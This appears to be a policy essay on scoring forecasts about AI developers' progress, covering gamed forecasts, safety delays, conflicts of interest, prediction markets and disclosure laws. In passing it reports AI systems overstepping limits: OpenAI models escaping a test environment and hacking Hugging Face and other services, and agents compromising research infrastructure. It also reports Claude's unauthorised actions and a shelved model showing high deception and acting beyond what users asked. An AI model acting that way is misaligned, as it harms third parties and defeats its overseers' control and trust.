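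A company's actions can also differ from its promises. Anthropic said in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it later paused some training in response to Claude's unauthorised actions. In November it went further and delayed its next large model. Anthropic was evidently still willing to slow down after dropping the pledge. But it chose the timing and length of both pauses, so they don't show whether it would pause if doing so let a competitor overtake it.

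### How much a safety measure achieves

A company can keep a commitment exactly and still achieve little. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a delay that Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* on the day Amodei announced it. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no safety or security incident prompted it.

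The AI Futures Project estimated the effect the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

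Anthropic is also trying out a shorter but repeated delay, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop later ones. These delays can add up, and Lifland expects them to have a larger effect. If Anthropic continued the practice while AI was increasingly automating its own development, he estimates it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

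In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay a later milestone, superintelligence (ASI), by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. These figures fit well with Lifland's, but they come from the same AI Futures Project model, so they are not independent confirmation.

Amodei and Lifland don't necessarily disagree about the six-week delay. A company can lose valuable time against its competitors without having much effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei also said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrived no later.

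Forecasters can't score the estimate of two to three days directly, because nobody will see what would have happened without the delay. They can test the underlying model's predictions about things they can observe, such as how much AI speeds up coding over the next year, and trust the estimate less if those predictions fail. They can also forecast whether the delay achieves its stated purpose, for example by asking whether an embedded evaluator will report by 31 March 2027 that Anthropic had raised its security and alignment standards before pretraining began.

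## How developers and forecasters might game the exercise

Publishing scores gives developers and forecasters a reason to improve their scores without forecasting any better. Nobody has scored AI developers this way for long enough to see how they respond. The closest evidence comes from company earnings, where outside forecasts have put executives under similar pressure for decades.

### Saying less and aiming low

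A developer can avoid a bad score by making its forecasts too vague to score. It can leave dates out of its announcements, replace "we expect" with "could", or publish several scenarios without saying which is most likely, as the Bank of England did in April 2026. If a yearly table covers only companies that publish numbers, a company that stops publishing them drops out of the table, while a more open competitor continues to have its misses recorded.

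A company may also have good reasons to forecast less. FCLT (2017), an organisation that promotes long-term investing, argues that quarterly earnings forecasts tie managers to short-term targets they set themselves. It still considers quarterly reports of actual results essential. Similarly, an AI developer could reasonably forecast fewer release dates and publish more measurements.

A shadow forecaster can show that a developer is becoming vaguer by counting how many of its predictions include a date, a probability and a definition. The forecaster should also publish a probability even when the developer doesn't, although this means more guesswork about what the developer meant and more disputes. Settlement criteria written in advance protect against a developer publishing a definition along with the result, as OpenAI did with its formal definition of a research intern.

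Easy targets are harder to spot, because a company that meets all its goals looks reliable. Suppose one developer sets ten goals that outsiders each give a 95% chance, and meets all ten. Another sets ten goals that outsiders each give a 50% chance, and meets seven. The first has the better success rate, but outsiders expected it to meet 9.5 goals, so it did only 0.5 better than expected. The second did 2 better. (Luck could easily explain a gap of 2, since the number of successes in ten independent even chances typically varies by about 1.6.)

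This comparison makes the outsiders' forecast the standard, so a developer can now look better by getting outsiders to expect less.

### Talking forecasters down

Managers of listed companies seem to talk down the forecasts they are judged against. Analysts forecast each company's earnings per share for the quarter, and investors compare the result with the analysts' latest figure. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) describes how managers influence that figure. Analysts usually start the quarter too optimistic. Managers then hint that the forecasts are too high, and the analysts, who have their own reasons to cooperate, lower them to a figure the company can beat. Investors reward the company for beating it, and managers can sell their shares at a good price soon afterwards.

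Richardson and colleagues tested this on 53,653 company-quarters from 1984 to 2001. Companies met or beat analysts' final forecast in 66% of quarters when insiders (directors and officers) were net sellers of shares afterward, and in 54% of other quarters. When analysts' first forecast of the quarter was too high, the share of cases in which they lowered it enough for the company to meet was 27% if insiders went on to sell and 21% if they didn't.

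The history also fits this explanation. Final forecasts became too low on average only in the 1990s, when companies were paying executives increasingly in share options. By 1997, 80% of companies also banned insiders from trading for a period before results, which pushed insiders' share sales into the weeks just after results. From 1992 the typical final forecast was only one cent per share below the result, but investors seem to care a great deal about whether a company beats or misses the forecast.

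None of this proves that managers misled anyone, because the researchers could not observe private conversations. Companies with selling insiders were also larger, faster growing and more often profitable, although the study tried to allow for such differences. Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki (2006), in *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets*, found that managers were more likely to give public guidance when analysts had started out too optimistic. Analysts reacted quickly, and their final forecasts were then more likely to be ones the company could meet. It is less clear whether the company gains overall. Rees and Twedt (2010), in *Earnings Guidance and Beating Analysts Forecasts*, note that some studies find that the share price falls when a company warns of lower earnings, which could cancel the reward for beating the new forecast.

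Research described by Washington University in St. Louis found that financial analysts often deliberately keep their earnings forecasts low to please managers, and put the good news in the text of their reports and in their share price targets. Clients who read the whole report are well informed, but everyone else sees a forecast that is too low. A shadow forecaster who depended on a developer for interviews or early access to models might be tempted to do the same.

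An AI developer could lower outside forecasts by telling forecasters that its next model is a modest improvement. Suppose outsiders expect a score of 90% on some test by December, but lower their forecast to 80% after a few discouraging conversations with the developer. If the model then scores 82%, it beats the last forecast by 2 points but misses the first by 8. Someone is probably managing expectations if forecasts repeatedly fall as the date approaches and results land just above them.

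Scoring the first forecast as well as the last makes this much less rewarding, and so does a public log of contacts between forecasters and developers. Both measures have drawbacks. Early forecasts miss real news that arrives later, so a developer that honestly warns of a problem would look worse than it should. Employees may also stop talking to forecasters who record every conversation.

### Meeting the date at the expense of safety

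Executives also admit they would harm their companies to meet a target. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and found that 78% would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, 55% would delay starting a project to avoid missing an earnings target, even if the delay destroyed value. Others said they deferred maintenance or hiring. Jamie Dimon and Warren Buffett, quoted by Call, Hribar and colleagues, complain that companies hold back on technology spending and research for the same reason.

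Outside forecasts can increase this pressure. W. P. Carey School of Business' *The dark side of analyst coverage* (2017) reports that the more analysts follow a company, the more strongly investors react to bad earnings news. Companies with more analysts are also especially likely to hit the forecast exactly or beat it by a penny, which suggests that managers adjust the numbers to do so.

Shortening safety testing is an AI developer's equivalent of deferring maintenance. If a shadow forecast gave a model a 90% chance of release by October, and a newspaper reported any delay as a failure, the company would have one more reason to cut testing short rather than delay the release. Outsiders might not find out until the model caused harm. OpenAI faced this choice twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

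Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service its models used to run code during training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with more restrictions. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on the latest models it intended to release.

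OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed the pause and said the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. By then OpenAI had another reason for caution, because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework.

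OpenAI estimated that, of its new safeguards, monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The restrictions that followed the July shutdown also led to a sharp fall in the computing power used for reinforcement learning. The extra restrictions that OpenAI placed on Astra after 7 August mostly changed which models it trained. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training runs OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The questions "Will OpenAI pause training on its newest models?" and "Will OpenAI reduce its training?" would therefore have had different answers that week.

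In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, blamed high levels of deception and the model's willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A scorer who recorded only release dates would have given OpenAI a better score for releasing a model it considered unsafe.

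### When "safety" becomes an excuse

A tracker should therefore record safety delays separately, but companies can use safety to excuse an ordinary delay. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some online commenters dismissed OpenAI's summer pause as marketing. One asked whether "paused for safety" would become the standard explanation for a disappointing training run, since outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Its revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, much less than investors had hoped, and its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

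Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected people to accuse OpenAI of shelving the model for publicity and thought they would probably be wrong. Many people in AI sincerely believe the technology is dangerous. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and OpenAI made the announcement the day before its developer conference, when it would have liked to have a new model to show. These are good reasons to doubt the accusation, but they don't rule out that the model was also disappointing in other ways. Jackson also accepts that outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for what happens next.

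Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision, but Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's pointed out that the available information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

The simplest rule, cancelling the question whenever a developer delays for safety, would be easy to abuse. Suppose a developer gives ten releases an 80% chance each of arriving on time, and six do. Its Brier score is

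(6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28,

which is worse than always saying 50%. If it persuades the scorer that three of the four delays were for safety and those questions disappear, the score becomes

(6 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64) / 7 ≈ 0.13.

If releases delayed for safety reasons are left out of the accuracy score, an overconfident forecaster can look like a good one. It is better to count the delay as a miss and add a label saying that the developer gave a safety reason. This is fair because anyone who gives a release an 80% chance should already have allowed for the model failing its safety tests. A developer that expects a delay can also lower its probability before the deadline, and the scorer can give it credit for the warning.

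A developer that wants a delay labelled a "safety delay" should have to announce it before the deadline, name the test result or incident that caused it, and say what would have to change before work resumes. An outside evaluator with access should then confirm the reason. Until that happens, the label should read "safety delay, unconfirmed".

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra meets the first two conditions. The summer pause does less well, because OpenAI disclosed it about four weeks after first shutting down the training service, and said only that it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting the largest run. Anthropic gave notice and a reason when it moved the deadline for its secure environment study, but the reason was a judgement about priorities, which an outsider can't easily confirm.

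Strict labels can also hurt a developer that did the right thing. A company may not be able to describe a security flaw publicly before fixing it, and an evaluator may take months to confirm the reason for the delay. Until then, the developer could have an unconfirmed delay on its record, so the published table should show the date when the evaluator expects to report.

### Forecasters who want attention

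Forecasters also compete for clients, grants and invitations. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) explain in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* how this can make forecasters disagree in public even when they agree in private. In their model, forecasters all have the same information, and employers pay them partly for accuracy over time and partly for the publicity that comes from being the one who got it right.

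To see how it works, suppose that 100 forecasters all privately believe that some AI milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, a 60% chance in 2028 and a 30% chance later. Those who name the right period share a prize of publicity worth 100 points. If everyone says 2028, each forecaster can expect

0.6 × 100 / 100 = 0.6 points.

Suppose 100 forecasters predict when an AI milestone will be reached, and those who are right split 100 points equally. They all believe the chance is 10% for 2027, 60% for 2028 and 30% for later. If everyone says 2028, each can expect 0.6 points, but a forecaster who switches to 2027 would be alone there and could expect 0.1 × 100 = 10 points. Forecasters therefore keep switching until no answer has a higher expected score than another. This happens when 10 say 2027, 60 say 2028 and 30 say later, because each can then expect 1 point. A reader would see disagreement,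 although all 100 forecasters believe the same thing.

Most real forecasters also care about accuracy, so the model predicts that those who depend most on publicity will be furthest from the average. In twenty years of Blue Chip growth forecasts, Laster and colleagues found that the average was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many regularly departed from it by a large amount. How far they departed varied by industry much as the model predicts.

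Some forecasters who don't control a decision may use their forecasts to influence it. Binder and Sekkel cite research on the Fed's interest rate committee, where all but one of the regional Reserve Bank presidents take turns voting. That research found that non-voting members who wanted higher interest rates systematically predicted more inflation than the consensus. A forecaster of AI progress who wants stricter laws could likewise shorten a timeline, and one who opposes them could lengthen it.

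### Forecasters who stay with the crowd

Other forecasters are too cautious. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows how wanting to look well informed can cause this. Suppose public evidence suggests an automated researcher is 36 months away, while a forecaster's private research suggests 20 months. If both are equally reliable, the honest forecast is the average, 28 months.

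Readers who assume the forecast is honest can work backwards from 28 and infer that the private research said 20. Later they will judge the forecaster's skill by how close that research came to the truth. But the forecaster's own best guess is that the truth is 28, so it would be better if readers believed the private research had said 28. To give that impression, the forecaster publishes

(36 + 28) / 2 = 32 months,

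which is closer to what everyone already thought.

Sensible readers would eventually notice a forecaster's bias and correct for it, and the forecaster would adjust in turn. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts can't remain both precise and honest under these conditions. The forecaster instead gives a rougher message, such as "sooner than most people think", which is unbiased but leaves out much of what the forecaster knows.

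They also analyse a contest in which only the best forecaster wins a prize. This reverses the temptation to herd, because many rivals will be near the public estimate of 36 months. Someone with private evidence for an early date does better to exaggerate it and say, for example, 24 months. So whether forecasters herd or exaggerate depends partly on how they are rewarded.

Career pressure seems to affect what forecasters publish. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after inaccurate or unusually bold forecasts. A junior researcher at an AI institute may have similar reasons not to publish a 2% forecast when every well-known forecaster says 30%.

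Both habits leave traces in a long enough record. The scorer can compare how far a forecaster was from the average with how far the outcome was from it:

outcome − average = b × (forecast − average) + error.

Let b be the average distance of outcomes from the average forecast, divided by the forecaster's distance from it. A value below 1 suggests that the forecaster exaggerates. For example, if the average forecast of a test score is 60, the forecaster says 80, and such scores turn out to be 70 on average, b is 0.5. If the forecaster had said 65, b would be 2, which suggests herding, or staying too close to the average forecast. This test works only over many questions, and an honest forecaster who misjudges the quality of their private evidence will produce the same values of b.

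A shadow forecasting group can remove some of the temptation to game the exercise by paying people according to their Brier scores instead of giving a prize to the winner. It can also collect all forecasts before showing anyone the average. But forecasters who can't see each other's work make avoidable mistakes, so the group could ask for a second forecast after discussion and publish both. It can do little to stop journalists from seeking out whoever forecasts the most surprising date.

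### Funding, former employers and investments

Conflicts of interest can bias forecasts without any dishonesty. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please a company's managers gave the managers' guidance more weight than it deserved, particularly before the company was due to issue shares. Their forecasts became less accurate, but their banks tended to win the business of selling those shares.

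An AI developer can fund the test that forecasters use to predict its progress. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which the AI Digest's forecasters predicted scores well, and had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed this only in December 2024 and later admitted that it should have been more open. The funding doesn't show that any score was wrong, but anyone forecasting OpenAI's results would have wanted to know about it.

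A former employee may know a company well and still be loyal to it or angry with it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worked at OpenAI until 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner also worked there, then wrote a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027 and founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. An investor whose forecast persuades others to buy the same shares gains even if the forecast proves wrong. But investors also lose money if they act on bad forecasts, so they have a stronger reason than most to be accurate.

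Grants from organisations that campaign about AI risk can create the opposite bias. A group that depends on such grants may find it uncomfortable to report that danger is further away than it had thought.

Every forecaster should publish their funders, recent employers and relevant investments next to the forecast. Excluding everyone with ties to developers would remove most of the people who understand the subject. A forecasting group can instead recruit people whose interests conflict with each other, and check whether those with ties to developers give systematically different answers from the rest. If they do, the group should publish a separate average for each set of forecasters.

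### Manipulating a market and trading on secrets

A prediction market needs no panel, but a developer or campaigner who wants an event to look more likely can buy contracts until the price rises. In theory this should fail, because other traders profit by selling at the inflated price. Hanson, Oprea and Porter rewarded some traders in a laboratory market for pushing prices up (*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, 2006). The other traders expected this and adjusted their offers, and prices remained about as accurate as they were without manipulators.

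Real markets don't always correct themselves so well. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, placed random bets in 817 online markets and tracked the prices. The bets' effect on prices faded but was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Many questions about AI developers would attract only a few dozen traders, so their prices could be cheap to move.

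A shadow forecaster who uses market prices can average them over a week instead of using the price at one moment. If someone pushes a contract from 20 cents to 60 for an hour, the weekly average rises by only about a quarter of a cent (40/168). But the average also takes days to fully reflect real news.

Employees who bet on inside information pose a different problem, because their forecasts may be right. An employee who knows that a model will miss its October date could buy 10,000 "no" contracts at 40 cents each, collect a dollar on each, and make a profit of $6,000. In February 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. For the same article, the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 OpenAI-related bets from 60 accounts as suspicious. Many of the accounts were new and had little or no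 trading history. This doesn't prove insider trading, since some lucky outsiders will also have new accounts.

Insider trading makes the market price more accurate, but it also makes the price partly an inside forecast, so comparing it with the developer's projection no longer tests what outsiders could have known. Honest traders also lose money to the insiders and may stop trading. In the worst case, an employee could delay a release or leave a safety document unfinished to win a bet.

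Developers can ban staff from trading on questions about the company, and market operators can check identities and hand over records when a company investigates. Enforcement is difficult when people trade anonymously or through friends. A forecasting group can protect its own record by treating a sudden price move just before an announcement as possible inside trading and comparing against the price from a month earlier. That price will be less accurate, but it is a fairer measure of what outsiders knew.

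### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even honest forecasts can become uninformative if people act on them. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, considered a proposal for a central bank to adjust interest rates until private forecasters expected inflation to be on target. If the bank succeeded, every forecast would equal the target whatever was happening in the economy. The bank would then learn nothing from the forecasts, and forecasters would have no reason to study the economy, because they could just repeat the target. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank can learn from private forecasts but still needs its own model of the economy.

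A government that tied AI rules directly to shadow forecasts could run into a similar problem. Suppose a law imposes strict controls whenever forecasters put the chance of a serious AI accident in the coming year above 5%, and the controls would cut the actual chance from 10% to 1%. Any forecast above 5% would trigger the controls and lower the chance to 1%, while any forecast of 5% or less would leave it at 10%, so whatever number the forecasters publish will be wrong.

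Forecasters can avoid this by publishing two probabilities of an accident, 10% without controls and 1% with them, and leaving the decision to the government. Only one can be scored, because the other situation won't occur. The pair can also mislead readers if governments usually impose controls when they have secret evidence of danger. Accidents may then be more common with controls than without them, and readers could take a correct forecast to mean that controls cause accidents. The question should therefore specify how the government decides, or ask what would happen if it chose at random.

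### Relying too much on one number

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, raise a different worry. People often want to act like others as well as to be right. An investor in AI, for example, does badly by buying too long before everyone else. A public forecast is useful for guessing what others will do, because everybody can see it, so people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. In their model the weight is

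α / (α + (1 − r)β),

where α is the precision of the public forecast, β is the precision of each person's own information, and r is how much people care about matching each other, from 0 to 1. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.) If both sources are equally precise and people care only about the truth, they give the public forecast a weight of 50%. If r is 0.75, the weight rises to 80%. When the public forecast is wrong, everyone then makes nearly the same mistake.

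Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public forecast can leave people worse off. Many readers took this as an argument against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information: Comment*, replied that the result needs unlikely conditions. Improving a public forecast does harm only if the forecast is less than one eighth as precise as people's own information, meaning its typical error is at least 2.8 times as large. In this model, publishing a forecast is always better than publishing none if it is at least as precise as people's own information.

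Svensson's reply is convincing for central banks, which employ hundreds of economists, but a new shadow forecast of AI may not deserve the same confidence. In the model with r at 0.75, a public forecast does more harm than good if it is less than half as precise as each reader's own information. Most members of the public know little about AI, so even a mediocre forecast would do them more good than harm, but it might not for specialists, especially on dates many years away. Publishing the range of individual forecasts instead of a single number would help readers see how uncertain the forecasts are, though newspapers will probably still quote the middle of the range.

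### Could short timelines speed up a race?

Some people fear that forecasting an early date for powerful AI makes it come earlier. A developer that believes a competitor is a year from automating research may cut its own safety testing to keep up. Investors may provide more money, and governments may treat the technology as a contest between countries. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) supports this fear with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger grows as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has the most to gain from skipping precautions.

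Others think secrecy is worse, because people who don't expect powerful AI soon won't prepare for it, and governments can't negotiate limits on something they consider decades away. Events in 2026 give this view some support. As progress accelerated, Pachocki and Amodei both called for companies to slow down, and OpenAI disclosed how much AI was speeding up its research, partly to inform a public debate. But their companies continued to build more capable models, so it is hard to say which effect of the shorter timelines was stronger.

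A shadow forecast probably does little to speed up a race when developers have already published earlier dates. Greenblatt gave a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, while one company said it expected it by then, so his forecast if anything gave developers less reason to hurry. The risk is greater when forecasters have inside access and discover that a company is further ahead than its competitors realise. They could then give the details to a government first and publish only a broad range of dates, but the public would learn less, and later, and would have to trust the government to act on what it knew.

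## Who would run it, with what access and what consequences

Most outside forecasters of AI developers' progress currently work alone or in small teams, and nothing obliges them to continue. A lasting scheme needs a host that can pay staff, protect confidential information and keep operating until the forecast outcomes are known. The realistic candidates are a volunteer or research group, a standing panel at a university or institute, a statutory body like the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and a team inside a government AI institute.

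### Volunteers and university panels

Volunteers can start at once, without anyone's permission. One person and some AI agents run the Hamburg tracker of AI 2027. Nonprofits can cover more companies. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), for example, draws on more than 150 papers, websites and other documents to assess what 13 organisations have disclosed about the effects of their models. But volunteers may lose interest or take jobs at AI companies, and the record could then stop years before the most important questions are settled.

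Some unofficial projects have lasted for decades. The Shadow Open Market Committee has existed since 1973. Two private bodies, the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, started the Survey of Professional Forecasters in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990. A research group could likewise produce the first few years of shadow forecasts about AI and then hand the project to a larger institution.

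A university or institute can provide a salaried editor and an archive that doesn't depend on one person. The shadow boards in New Zealand and Australia have hosts like this. A panel would still have to renew its grants every few years and would need to turn down money and free computing from the companies it scores. Like the volunteers, it would work mostly from public documents.

### A statutory body

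The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has roughly 50 staff and costs about £5 million a year. It has several protections that an AI forecaster could copy. A 2011 law requires it to evaluate its forecasts every year and explain why they differed from what happened (Livermore, 2026, *Office for Budget Responsibility*, a minister's answer to Parliament). The finance minister nominates the members of its governing committee, but a committee of MPs has to approve them. The OBR's *Headline news* quotes the MPs' finding that one nominee had enough "personal independence". The OBR also publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers and their advisers (OBR, 2026).

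The OBR has a legal right to the government information it needs. An AI equivalent would need a similar right to information from private AI companies. Most of these are American, so a law passed in another country could be hard to enforce.

A body that holds confidential information can leak it by mistake. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally made its forecast accessible too early on the day of the government's budget, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned soon afterwards. A similar mistake by a forecaster with details of an unreleased AI model could do more damage.

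### A government AI institute

The UK's AI Security Institute probably has the best access of any existing candidate. Its parent department, DSIT, reports that the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says the staff includes former OpenAI and Google employees, who would understand what developers showed them.

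But the institute has no regulations to enforce, so its access depends on developers' goodwill. Its department also promotes the industry, and in November 2025 set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. A minister trying to attract investment from a developer might not welcome an official forecast that the developer will miss its safety goals.

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers but may have too few staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice wrote that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the office. They called for a foresight unit, and for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A foresight unit could make shadow forecasts as part of its normal work.

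The costs below are rough estimates based on the OBR's cost per person.

| Host | Independence | Funding | Access | Staying power | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer or research group | High, if donors don't interfere | Donations and unpaid time | Public documents | Low | Up to £200,000 |
| University or institute panel | High, with several funders | Grants | Mostly public documents | Medium | £300,000 to £1 million |
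| Statutory body | Protected by law, though ministers nominate its leaders | Taxes or a levy | A legal right, if the law grants one | High | About £5 million |
| Team in a government AI institute | Limited, because it answers to a minister | Taxes | Good, through agreements with developers | Medium | £500,000 to £1 million on top of the institute's budget |

A university panel looks like the best place to start, because it is cheap and wouldn't require a law for an untested method. A statutory body makes more sense once a few years of results show that the forecast questions can be settled fairly.

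Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers will share the running costs of a new state office that administers the law, so they will pay without choosing whom they pay. If six companies equally split the cost of a body the size of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, each would pay a little over £800,000 a year.

### What developers must already disclose

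The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires the document that a shadow forecaster would most like to see. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter* (quoted here from the Future of Life Institute's copy), developers who sign must define measurable levels of dangerous capability, called systemic risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. Measure 1.1 requires them to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached.

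Developers can give the estimates as date ranges or probability distributions, and they have to justify them and state their assumptions and uncertainties. An outsider reading a blog post has to guess at nearly all of this. Each update to the document needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

The estimates don't have to be public. Developers give the AI Office the full text within five business days of approving it. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The code's introduction also says that information about future developments is subject to change, so a developer whose estimate proves wrong has probably not broken the code.

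Developers shouldn't find the estimates hard to write, since METR (2025) has published a sample framework with a section for them. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that companies and officials have discussed combining companies' estimates into one for the whole industry. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, which covers their next meeting in July 2026, doesn't mention the idea. A combined estimate would protect individual companies' secrets, but nobody could use it to score each one. The AI Office could instead score each company privately, or release each estimate once its date has passed.

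California's SB 53 gives forecasters more public material. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that gives the model's release date, summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes the role of outside evaluators. A forecaster can use these documents to settle questions about release dates and to notice when a developer changes its safety commitments.

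The law also keeps some of the most useful information private. About every three months, developers send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, which may be months ahead of anything on sale. A California Assembly analysis lists this confidentiality among lawmakers' changes to the bill. From 2027, the state will publish yearly reports on safety incidents, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), but the figures will be anonymous and combined, so forecasters could predict the total number of incidents but not score a particular company.

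New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office, whose first annual report is due in 2028.

The RAISE Act has a potentially large gap. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anthropic's chief architect wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If those models also fall below the threshold when operations are counted as the law specifies, Anthropic could release a very capable model without having to publish a report on it. A forecaster who asks whether a developer will publish a risk report should therefore check whether the law requires one for that model.

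### The White House deadlines

In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the US government. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the following:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
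|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The wording affects scoring. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, so that item is a goal, while the others are commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December, fully keep its promise and still have no completed audit a year later.

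Each company will also choose, and presumably pay, its own auditor. The EU code defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer, and an auditor who hopes for another contract next year might not qualify. California's lawmakers considered requiring independent audits from 2030 but dropped the idea before SB 53 passed, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

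OpenAI has asked for a stricter rule on recursive self-improvement. In September, it wrote that it and other companies should have to track their progress towards it publicly. OpenAI plans to keep publishing its own figures even without such a law, while protecting security and proprietary information. A legal requirement would be most useful to forecasters if it specified the measurements, because otherwise each company could choose figures that made it look fast or slow.

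Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on sharing information privately. Governments may end up much better informed, while outside forecasters learn little more than they do now.

### The access dilemma

Someone who works inside a developer can see unreleased models, training plans and missed internal deadlines. A similar advantage once helped the Federal Reserve's staff beat commercial forecasters. But an AI developer can redact insiders' reports, end their access or require them to keep quiet. An evaluator who publishes a forecast giving the company a 10% chance of meeting its main safety goal may not be invited back.

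Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside testers usually get. When it publishes its policy proposal on these evaluators, forecasters should check whether they can publish probabilities as well as findings, and whether Anthropic can dismiss them without giving a public reason.

Under the EU code, developers can't retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But these protections apply to tests of models already on the market, so they don't cover someone who forecasts what an unreleased model will do.

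Delayed publication is one remedy. The Fed waits five years to release its staff forecasts, but that would be too long for AI. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double 15 times in that time. A delay of six to twelve months, or until the company releases the model concerned, would protect most secrets and still leave time to learn from the result.

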